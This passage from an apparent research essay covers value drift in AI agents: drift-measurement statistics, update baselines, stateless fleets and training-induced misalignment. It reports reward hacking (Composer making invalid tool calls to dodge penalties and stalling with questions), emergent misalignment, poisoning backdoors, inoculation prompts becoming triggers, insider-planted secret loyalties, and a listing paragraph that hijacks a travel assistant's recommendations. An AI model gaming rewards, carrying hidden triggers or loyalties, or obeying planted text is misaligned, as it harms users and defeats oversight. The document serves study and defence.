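Kaplan measures drift with questions that are each designed to reveal one disposition, such as whether the model would accept being stopped by its operator. One set of 30 questions covers self-interest, meaning whether the model declines resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task needs, and another 30 cover acceptance of oversight. A separate model rewrites each of these questions in six ways. A third set contains 35 harmful requests, which have no paraphrases. A language model from a different family classifies each reply, and the share of aligned replies is the model's score. Kaplan compares two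 versions on identical wordings of each question, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Since paraphrases of one question tend to get similar answers, he counts each question, not each paraphrase, as one independent piece of evidence.

Next, in the null test, each model answers every question twice. The true difference between the two rounds is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On self-interest, two rounds from the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference looked statistically significant in 2 of 40 cases, which is what chance predicts at the usual 5 per cent level. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness and only 2 to 16 per cent from the classifier, so adding questions would improve the test far more than improving the classifier.

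To create changes of known size, Kaplan trained two open models further on 6,000 answers to medical questions. He varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all and kept the questions and the amount of training the same. His tables report drift as the difference between each copy's score and the score of the copy trained on only correct answers.

The last step is to calculate the minimum detectable drift, the smallest true change that the test would detect 80 per cent of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, because a result is significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for 80 per cent of results to be significant. On self-interest, the minimum was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, because nearly all its answers were aligned and so varied little. It was between 6.5 and 11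 points for the same model with reasoning off and for Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. On the short set of harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions.

Kaplan calculates that a study would need about 4,000 independent replies from each version to distinguish a misalignment rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent.

The table gives the change in aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with the copy that saw only correct advice.

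| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

Qwen looked unchanged with reasoning on even when three quarters of its training data were harmful, but the same weights gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often with reasoning off. On medical questions outside its training data, this copy gave harmful advice in 2 per cent of its answers with reasoning on and 42 per cent with it off. Measurements of its internal activity had also moved most of the way towards those of the copy trained only on harmful data.

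In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of this drift, cutting the 75 per cent copy's measured drift from 21 points to 5. Less than 2 per cent of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, so the model does not seem to have been reaching selfish conclusions and then concealing them. Kaplan thinks that the harmful examples, which contained no reasoning, may have changed mainly the model's direct answers, or that reasoning allows its earlier safety training to take effect again.

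For an operator, the reasoning setting is part of the version. Suppose a company installs new weights in March, tests them only with reasoning on, and sees no change in the agent's behavior. In May it switches reasoning off to save money, and the agent becomes markedly more self-interested. The engineers will naturally suspect the May change, but the March weights are also part of the cause. The company would have caught the problem in March if it had tested the new weights with reasoning both on and off.

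An overall score can also hide drift on a single dimension. In a preliminary run covering seven dimensions of alignment, the fully harmful copy's total score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while its score on self-interest fell by about 18 points.

Measured drift also depends on which model the new version is compared with. Kaplan compared against a copy trained on correct advice to isolate the effect of the harmful content. But training on correct advice itself lowered refusals of harmful requests, by 19 points in Llama and by 31 in Qwen with reasoning off, although Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and calls them exploratory. A company that replaced the original model with the copy trained on correct advice would want to know about this drop, and it would see it only by comparing the new version with the one it had been using.

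The experiments cover two small open models, two training topics and drift that Kaplan induced on purpose. He did not test any supplier's update, and the main experiments asked every question in a chat rather than testing an agent as it worked with tools. Readings of the same model on different servers varied by up to 3 points, about as much as the smallest drift the method can detect in the best case. The method also can't detect a change in a disposition that no question covers, and its readings could be misleading if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

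### Drift in deployed models

The best-known early measurement is by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. How a model handles sensitive questions is closer to a disposition than its mathematics, which is a capability. According to Kaplan, they also reported how often a single version's answers changed when it was asked again (2.8 and 7.0 per cent), which few later studies have done. By contrast, Facchini cites work by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 showed largely the same biases in managerial decisions.

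Several studies have compared successive generations of models. According to Kaplan's summary, Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations each of the Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models on five benchmarks related to trust. Across 180 evaluations, it found that neighbouring generations differed by well over what chance would produce. It measured this difference as the average absolute size of the changes, so improvements and losses both add to it. Developers also intend new generations to behave differently, and without a record of what they intended, nobody can tell how much of the difference was value drift.

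Kirgis and colleagues came closer to comparing versions under one name. They had a language model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 14 conversations of 20 turns each, and scored the replies of gpt-5-chat-latest. In August 2025, an earlier project using the same opening prompts had found about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In October, Kirgis and colleagues found roughly the reverse ratio. GPT-4o, tested through its own movable name both times, hardly changed, so the test probably didn't cause the difference.

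This was a large change of disposition, but probably not value drift. It went in the direction that public pressure, lawsuits and the companies' own statements pointed, and OpenAI can move the name to a newer model whenever it likes. But an outside firm that had built an agent on the August model had neither made nor approved the change.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that a model's behaviour depended on how people accessed it. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app, and it referred people to outside help 40 times as often in the app. Someone who tests a model through one and deploys it through the other could mistake this difference for drift.

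Facchini repeated the investment test after a year. Of the four models from September 2025, only one was still available in the same way under its old name, and its bias towards elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. The successors of the other models had the same bias in different sizes and forms. So the bias largely persisted, but the exact measurements went out of date. Huang's supplement also records behaviour that drifted while the model identifier stayed the same.

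The most puzzling case involves a dated snapshot, whose model weights should not change. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as a judge. Another model answered tasks with one of 11 prompting strategies, GPT-4o picked the better of two answers, and a program gave more weight to the strategies that won. Liu measured how much earlier practice on text tasks affected the final strategy weights on visual tasks, where 0 means no effect. In May 2026, eight runs gave values between 0.74 and 1.74. In June, eight runs with the same protocol and model name all gave exactly 0. Liu concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation.

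Liu observed only that the effect vanished and then returned. On 27 June, five runs through a different service averaged 1.25. The update is a weak inference, because the May and June runs reached GPT-4o through a proxy, a third-party service that forwards requests, which might have sent them to another model or returned faulty replies. All eight runs gave exactly zero, which is strange for a process that picks strategies at random but would make sense if the judge's verdicts had never reached the program and the weights had never moved. The paper is inconsistent about whether Liu repeated the test on OpenAI's official interface. The case is better evidence about the risks of reaching a model through a proxy than about OpenAI's handling of its snapshots.

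### Many small updates and the choice of baseline

All these studies compare two points in time, but an agent may go through dozens of updates. Suppose a company's assistant accepts corrections in 95 per cent of sessions, and each of ten updates lowers that share by 1.5 percentage points. Before each release, the company compares the new version with the previous one and blocks any drop of 3 points or more, the smallest change that Kaplan's questions could reliably detect in the best case. Every update passes, but after the tenth the share has fallen to 80 per cent.

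A real test is noisy, so this outcome is not certain. A minimum detectable drift of 3 points implies a standard error of 3/2.8, or about 1.07 points. A true drop of 1.5 points would then measure as 3 or more about 8 per cent of the time, and all ten updates would pass with a probability of about 43 per cent, assuming fresh samples for each comparison. The company would do better to investigate every statistically significant drop, not only those of 3 points or more. Each update would then have a 29 per cent chance of raising an alarm, and all ten would pass without one only about 3 per cent of the time. But an engineer who reruns the test after an alarm has a 71 per cent chance of finding no significant drop, and may well conclude that the alarm was false.

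A baseline is the version that a new one is compared with. If the company keeps the original version as a fixed baseline, the difference reaches 3 points at the second update and 4.5 at the third. The same test would detect these differences about 80 and 99 per cent of the time, respectively. It needs no more questions than before because the drift itself is larger.

Statisticians know this problem from drug trials, where it is called bio-creep. If each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, the approved drugs can gradually get worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem for diagnostic software. Their rule let a new version be up to 5 points worse on one of two accuracy measures if it was better on the other. Each new version from the simulated manufacturer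 lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two. When the rule compared each version only with the last approved one, both measures ended up significantly worse than at the start.

But a fixed baseline does not protect gains made after the start. In another simulation, the software improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Comparing new versions with the original let nearly all of them through, because even a much worsened version was still better than the first. Comparing them with the latest version worked well in this case.

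Feng and colleagues propose two remedies. One requires a new version to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version. The other is more lenient and keeps a separate benchmark, which changes only when a version proves better than the current benchmark. In their simulations, both limited bio-creep without blocking many real improvements. However, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such error guarantees hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. An agent's users and their requests change over the years, so an operator has to update its test requests from time to time and run both the old baseline and the new version on them.

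Moving the benchmark only after an improvement works for medical software because a more accurate diagnosis is always better. Many dispositions can't be ranked this way. An assistant that refuses more requests isn't necessarily better or worse, so a person has to decide when to move the baseline for refusals, because a statistical test can't. If the company deliberately tightens its policy on hacking, it should record the new refusal rate for hacking requests as the baseline for those requests and leave all other baselines unchanged. Otherwise, approving the intended change would also approve any unintended changes that came with it.

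Sometimes the baseline changes because the supplier retires the old model, as happened to two of the four models in Facchini's study. An operator can prepare by saving the old version's replies to a fixed set of questions, as Kaplan recommends. It can then score the old and new replies with the same classifier. But it can no longer run both versions on the same server, and Kaplan saw a 3-point variation between servers, so small differences from the saved replies would be weak evidence of drift.

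## The argument that the risk moves to the update pipeline

A company that tests each new version against a baseline, and leaves the agent alone in between, is assuming that drift arrives with updates. The argument for that assumption has five steps:

1. A stateless agent carries nothing from one session to the next.
2. A lasting change in its behaviour therefore requires a change in the version or in the inputs.
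3. Versions change often, and the changes come through a small number of pipelines.
4. One update reaches every instance of the agent at once.
5. So the update pipeline is the main remaining entry point for value drift.

The conclusion also depends on new inputs not being value drift themselves. This holds because value drift is a change in dispositions, which belong to F_v as a whole. An unfamiliar input can reveal a part of F_v that nobody had seen, but it doesn't alter F_v. The claims about frequency and reach mostly concern how often drift could enter and how many agents it would affect.

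### Drexler's AI services

Drexler (2019) made an early version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler expected a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing an aircraft. Research and development, itself increasingly automated, would produce new services and improve old ones. Improvement would therefore happen in development, and the services would not need to modify themselves. Writers on AI risk had often imagined a single agent instead, one that pursues its own goals in the world and becomes more capable each time it rewrites itself.

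Drexler argued that people tend to confuse learning with competence because the two are closely connected in humans. But an expert who could no longer form long-term memories would still be an expert. AI developers routinely separate learning from competence, and a released version can be "a fixed, stable software object".

His example is the self-driving car. A car does not learn from its own trips. The manufacturer collects data from the whole fleet, trains better software, tests it and sends it to every car. With *N* cars, it gathers a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time it would need with one. If it promptly corrects the cause of each new error, the probability that any particular car encounters that error is at most about 1/*N*. This bound makes sense for faults that cars encounter one at a time on the road, but it fails for a fault that an update introduces, because every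 car receives that fault at the same time.

Drexler listed many risks and did not claim that this arrangement makes AI safe. He wrote that separate levels for development and performance give people points of control, but warned that "levels can be collapsed".

Drexler's later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* restates the position for current AI, arguing that developers train a model before deploying it and that a frozen model is stable. The essay also compares AI training with evolution. Animals that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so self-preservation became fundamental to every animal. Developers instead select models for task performance, and a model's own survival is not part of the training objective. Drexler concludes that a persistent drive to survive depends on design choices and does not automatically come with high capability.

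Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) argued that unified agents with open-ended goals were more likely to outcompete collections of separate services, partly because many tasks don't divide neatly into parts. To write his critique, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. Combining services that need the same abilities is also more efficient, and a combined system that learned new tasks as quickly as people do would not need constant retraining. Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process wherever they slowed it down.

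Drexler and Ngo were each partly right. A few general models now do work that Drexler expected specialized systems to do, yet suppliers still mostly train a model, freeze it and release it. Ngo's point about retraining is the more serious objection to the argument. If agents that learn on the job outcompete those that don't, few agents will be stateless, and the argument will apply only to those few. The spread of persistent memory suggests that this is already happening to some extent. The success of general models, however, supports the claim that the risk is concentrated in a small number of pipelines, since a fault in one widely used model can reach agents in unrelated industries.

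### Changing inputs and frozen versions

A stateless agent's values can also drift through text it leaves in files or on websites, unless the operator wipes those places between sessions or reviews changes to them.

Inputs also change as the world changes and as attackers learn. Suppose the travel assistant runs the same version from January to June. In April a hotel owner discovers that adding a particular paragraph to a listing makes the assistant recommend that hotel above all others, and by June hundreds of listings contain the paragraph. The assistant's recommendations have changed, perhaps permanently, without any update.

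A defender of the argument can correctly reply that the weakness was there from the start, because the same paragraph would have worked in January. The lasting remedy is probably a new version that ignores the paragraph. But the January tests could hardly have included a trick that nobody had invented yet, so an operator who watches only her updates would miss the problem. The argument is about value drift, and a stateless agent can start to cause harm without its values changing.

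Some operators keep a version frozen for a year or more, so the argument's claim that versions change often does not apply to them. The rest of the argument should still hold, because if drift arrives with updates, an operator who accepts none should see very little of it. However, a frozen agent keeps its known faults, including the one that hotel owners are exploiting, and the supplier eventually retires the model.

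The operator then has to accept all the changes from a long period at once. In the models that Fan and colleagues tested, scores on trust benchmarks moved by an average of 8 percentage points between neighbouring generations, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance. Nearly half of the 40 changes were for the worse. An operator who skips a generation combines two such changes, which makes the source of a new problem harder to find.

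Suppliers often release a version to a small share of users first, and some customers stay on an older snapshot, so an update does not always reach every instance at once. The same model can also behave differently under different system prompts. If a new model gives in too easily when a user objects, this may do great damage in an agent that approves refunds and almost none in one that lists flights. Still, one mistake by a supplier can reach most of its customers within weeks, which is very unlikely when agents drift independently.

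### Lineages with a memory

A deeper objection accepts that each agent is stateless and looks at the succession of versions. Developers often train a new version partly on what earlier versions did. Let *h*ₙ be the record of all sessions run on version *v*ₙ, and let *d*ₙ be everything else that goes into the next version, such as new data, code and the developers' decisions. Then

*v*ₙ₊₁ = *U*(*v*ₙ, *h*ₙ, *d*ₙ),

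where *U* stands for the update process. Because *h*ₙ helps determine *v*ₙ₊₁, this month's sessions can change how the agent behaves next month. The line of versions, or lineage, is stateful even though no agent in it is.

The delay can be much shorter than a month. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on its users' behaviour. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and uses these to adjust the weights. It then tests the new version and deploys it if the tests show no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. When it compared versions on live users, the improved model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the codebase,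 and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

The same process taught Composer two unintended habits. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as negative examples. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since the reward function did not penalize it for code it hadn't written. The engineers changed the reward function after monitoring showed that the model was editing less and less.

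Readiness to ask before acting is a disposition, and Cursor wants some of it. Cursor did not intend the excess, which came from many separate sessions that had no access to one another.

Jackson and colleagues think such habits are harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will object. They also argue that if the reward accurately measures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. But the reward may measure only what users respond well to, and people who enjoy flattery won't complain about it.

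Versions can also shape their successors through the text and code they write. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that a preference for owls faded but survived ten generations of models, even though each was a fresh copy of the same base model trained only on its predecessor's number sequences. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase by May 2026, and an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes. Anthropic warns that if models come to build their successors, rare misalignment could compound across generations. It presents this as one possible future, alongside others in which alignment succeeds.

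Values can drift in a lineage that has no goals of its own, because drift only requires training to strengthen a tendency nobody asked for. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that current AI systems have narrow, context-dependent targets and no desire for self-preservation like that of evolved creatures. Composer's broken tool calls are consistent with this view, since the rewards explain them well enough.

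The objection does not refute the conclusion, because a lineage's memory can reach a stateless agent only through an update. But it makes the word "stateless" less reassuring than many people would expect. An operator who chose a stateless agent so that it would not learn from users may find that it still does, whenever the supplier updates the model. Such a pipeline can cause drift even if no engineer makes a mistake and no attacker gets in.

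The pause before each release still separates such a lineage from an agent that learns continuously, because it gives the developer a fixed version to test and a chance to refuse to ship it. A five-hour cycle leaves enough time for automatic tests but little for people to read transcripts or discuss whether a new habit is desirable. The lineage's memory is also in the weights, where people can't read it as they could an agent's notes.

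### Moved, reduced and concentrated risk

Suppose a company has 10,000 agents that learn separately, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of harmful drift in a given month. On average 10 of them will drift. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically is from its average, is

√(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 3.2.

In more than 99 months out of 100, between 3 and 20 agents will drift.

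The company then replaces them with 10,000 stateless copies of a single version and installs one update a month. Each update has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harmful drift in every copy. The average is still 10 agents a month, but the actual number is always either 0 or 10,000, and the standard deviation is

10,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 316.

A bad month comes about once in 83 years, and when it comes, every agent drifts.

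Risk moves when drift enters at a different point, falls when the expected amount of drift falls, and becomes concentrated when the same expected amount comes in rarer, larger events. In this example, the risk has moved from the individual agents to the update pipeline and become concentrated, but it has not fallen.

If every drifting agent cost the company $1,000, the expected loss would be $10,000 a month either way. But a month with 10,000 drifting agents would probably cost far more than a thousand times as much as a month with 10, because the company may have no backup when every agent drifts. When only 10 drift, the other 9,990 can take over their work and employees can correct the mistakes.

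Most real fleets are somewhere in between. If *N* is the number of agents, *p* the probability that any one of them drifts and *ρ* the correlation between any two, the variance of the number that drift is

*N* × *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

The standard deviation, which is the square root of this, is 3.2 when *ρ* is 0 and 316 when *ρ* is 1. A correlation of just 0.01 raises it to about 32. Agents that learn separately from similar customers may therefore be much less independent than they appear.

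The risk also depends on how often updates arrive, so a failure rate per update is not enough to judge it. Cursor's fastest pace would produce about 1,750 updates a year. If each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one bad update in a year would be 83 per cent. The 0.1 per cent rate is illustrative, not an estimate for Composer, whose small updates may well be safer.

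Concentrating the risk in updates also makes inspection much less work. If it takes 20 hours to examine one agent thoroughly, the company would need 200,000 hours every month to examine 10,000 agents that learn separately, but only 20 hours per update to examine the stateless fleet, because every copy has the same dispositions. Sampling wouldn't help much with the separate agents. If 10 of the 10,000 have drifted, a random sample of 100 will miss all of them about 90 per cent of the time.

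If the examination catches nine out of ten bad updates, the expected number of drifting agents falls from 10 a month to 1, though the risk is still concentrated, with a standard deviation of 100 agents. The company could spend 2,000 hours examining each update and still use only a hundredth of the time it would need to examine all the separate agents. Whether statelessness reduces the risk therefore depends a lot on whether someone does this work and how many bad updates the tests can catch.

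The company could also divide its agents between two suppliers. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with formalizing the problem that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still make society worse off, because everyone makes the same mistakes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that agents built on one base model are poor backups for each other, since they can all fail on the same input.

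Changing suppliers may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' errors are correlated, and that the correlation is stronger for larger models and for models from the same company. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from one company. It found no effect from sharing a provider, so the two papers' results differ on how much the company matters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that simply counting providers or model families may overstate a system's diversity.

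This evidence concerns mistakes that models make on similar tasks, which differ from bad updates. Two suppliers' models may misread the same news story, but a faulty training run at one supplier does not normally cause a faulty run at the other. If the updates fail independently and each supplier serves 5,000 agents, the average number of agents that drift is still 10 a month, but the standard deviation falls from 316 to about 223. The chance that all 10,000 drift in the same month falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. But the company using the agents has two updates to examine each month, and the chance that at least one is bad doubles to about 0.2 per cent.

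## How training a new version changes its values

An update with new weights can turn out badly for several reasons. The developer may have made a mistake in training. An outsider or an employee may have secretly planted material in the training data. Or the developer may have trained the new model on another model's output and passed on habits that nobody had noticed. These problems arise at different steps of training and leave different traces, so a check that catches one can miss the others.

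Much of the evidence concerns fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Suppliers do this in post-training, and some let their customers do it too. For instance, the travel site could fine-tune its supplier's model on 5,000 of its best conversations to try to improve its recommendations.

### Accidents in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can weaken its refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers. They sent the models 330 harmful requests from categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1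 per cent for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect.

The researchers suggest that the models may have partly forgotten their safety training, or that practice in being helpful may have made them less likely to refuse. Adding 500 examples of refusals to Alpaca brought GPT-3.5's rate down to 19.7 per cent, and adding 1,000 did no better. Both models are now obsolete and the percentages are out of date, but a travel site that checked its 5,000 conversations for dangerous content would still find nothing wrong. The damage shows up only when someone tests refusals before and after the training.

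In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code and found that it gave stereotypically malicious answers to unrelated questions. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up by other researchers, models trained this way encouraged users to harm themselves and declared that AI should enslave humans. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment because narrow training had unintentionally made the model broadly misaligned, with dispositions its developers would reject. Experts the team surveyed before publication had not expected this result. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI paper, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

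The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the test. In a common version of the test, researchers ask a model eight open-ended questions many times, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and alignment. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 on coherence and below 30 on alignment. The effect was particularly strong in GPT-4o, but a reader commenting on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* points out that the original team's Qwen-2.5-32B models gave misaligned answers only 4 to 5 per cent of the time, and the follow-up's replication 6 per cent. The commenter attributes the higher figures to hand-picked questions and to prompts that resembled the training data.

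Fine-tuning on harmless data may be enough to produce misalignment rates of a few per cent. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes models fine-tuned on odd but harmless preferences. A model with unusual aesthetic tastes gave 918 coherent answers, of which 54 (5.9 per cent) counted as misaligned. The rate was 4.5 per cent for a model with tastes such as toilet humour. An earlier study had found 4.0 per cent after training on explicitly misaligned code. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* says that the usual scoring overstates the problem. It reports apparent misalignment in the small model Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning on several benign datasets, but a reading of the answers showed that many did not fit the definition of misalignment.

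These criticisms weaken the claim that small models learn general malice from bad code, but they are less reassuring for an operator. If fine-tuning on harmless but odd data unintentionally makes one answer in twenty worse, that is still value drift.

Training a model to give bad answers about code can also worsen its answers on other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. This is roughly because "give bad answers" is a simpler change to the weights than "give bad answers about code and good ones about everything else". The misbehaviour doesn't spread evenly across questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning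 partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards. Two suppliers who fine-tune different models on the same data may therefore get different drift.

Internal activity can also give early warning of misalignment. In OpenAI's experiments, an internal feature associated with a misaligned persona became active when 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while the behavioural test still showed no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only once that share had reached between 25 and 75 per cent. The drift in Kaplan's medical-advice models also grew with the share of harmful data. The damage was easy to repair. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 35 steps of further training on correct health advice left only 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned.

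A repair like this may be less complete than it looks. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which benign data or further fine-tuning removed misaligned answers to ordinary prompts, but the answers came back when a prompt resembled the original training material. A developer who tests a repaired model only on everyday questions could easily conclude that the problem is gone.

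### Rewards for cheating

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, including cheating. A coding model might learn to make the tests report success without solving the problem, much as Composer learned to make broken tool calls. Developers call this reward hacking. It is a bad habit limited to one kind of task unless it spreads to the model's behavior elsewhere.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat during training then became more broadly misaligned. They trained it on real coding tasks from the environment Anthropic uses for its products, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. The article's headline claims that the model hid dangerous intent 70 per cent of the time, but this figure is a poor guide to how often such a model would do harm in actual use because it comes with no account of which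 answers it covers.

The study identified three remedies: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable. A model that takes a permitted shortcut is not defying anyone, so rewarding it presumably does less to strengthen a general tendency to defy people. Inoculation prompting almost eliminated blatant misalignment, and Anthropic uses the technique when it trains Claude.

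Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports OpenAI's August 2026 finding that one of its training runs likewise rewarded some unintended workarounds. Rewards based on users' approval can cause similar problems, as they did in the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

The evidence of such an accident is in the training run's transcripts and their scores. Before the run, a reviewer can inspect only the tasks and the scoring rule, since there is no dataset. The reviewer can look for loopholes in the rule, but a capable model may find ones the reviewer missed, so somebody also has to read what the model did to earn its rewards.

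### Poisoned data from outside

An outsider can change a model's behaviour by poisoning its training data, which means adding examples designed to cause the change. Attackers usually aim for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in the user's message. Pre-training data is the easiest to poison because much of it comes from the public web, where anyone can publish.

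In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They were testing the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an impossible amount for a large model. Each poisoned document began as normal text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

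The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

So few documents are very hard to find by sampling. That model was trained on about 260 billion tokens. If its documents averaged 1,000 tokens each, about one in a million was poisoned, and a reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1 per cent chance of finding any. A program could read them all, but if it wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand, someone would have to check 260,000 false alarms.

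Post-training is vulnerable to the same attack, since developers often get training examples from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, stresses that it covers simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. The backdoor makes a model write gibberish, which is hardly a change of values. The study shows that an outsider can probably get a backdoor into a pre-trained model, but the researchers did not test whether it would survive the safety training that follows and reach customers. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

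Clarke and colleagues found cases in which poisoned examples had almost no effect until the researchers added clean ones. They first trained Qwen3-8B only on 600 short requests to name a bird, each beginning with the name Michael and answered with a bird name from the 1830s that has fallen out of use. When a "Michael" then asked about other things, the model adopted a 19th-century persona in only 8.1 per cent of answers. After the researchers added 20,000 similar requests from "James" and "Alice", answered with bird names still in use, the rate for Michael rose to 71.9 per cent and stayed low for other names. The model that judged the answers was rather lenient, so the true rates are probably lower.

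Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael and the request for a bird always occur together, so either could account for the old-fashioned answers. Training links these answers to the request, because the request is more prominent and a small change to the weights is enough to learn the link. Michael's name then has little effect in conversations about other things. The clean examples pair the same request with modern answers, so only the name can explain the old-fashioned ones.

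Let *n* be the number of poisoned examples and *m* the number of clean ones, and let *q* measure how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is then

*L* = 1 / [1 + *c*/*n* + *c*/(*a* + *qm*)],

where *a* and *c* stand for how strongly training resists blaming the task and the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values that the researchers chose, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, a set of 5,000 poisoned examples gives *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to 0.76, while adding any number of unrelated examples (*q* = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

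This can also happen without an attacker. In another experiment, the "poison" was examples of reward hacking under an inoculation prompt, and the clean examples were the model's own honest answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 4.3 per cent of unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt. Training only on the reward-hacking examples raised this to 6.7 per cent. When only a fifth of the examples involved reward hacking, the rate peaked at 15.7 per cent, while the rate under the normal prompt stayed at about 4.5 per cent. A developer who uses inoculation prompting on some of the data could therefore turn the prompt into a trigger by accident, and a test under a normal prompt would miss it.

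### Loyalties planted by an insider

An employee of the developer has advantages over an outsider. She may be able to add examples after reviewers have approved a dataset, alter the scoring rule in reinforcement learning, or fine-tune the finished weights once more before release. She may also know which tests the model will face. The most serious worry is a secret loyalty, a disposition to covertly advance the interests of a particular person or organization. Davidson and colleagues (2025) describe such loyalties as a risk factor for AI-enabled coups.

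The experimental evidence comes from purpose-built models. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned three Qwen-2.5 models (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) on about 60,000 invented conversations. The models learned to encourage users to act on extreme views when doing so would benefit a certain politician, and to refuse when the user lacked those views or a different politician stood to benefit.

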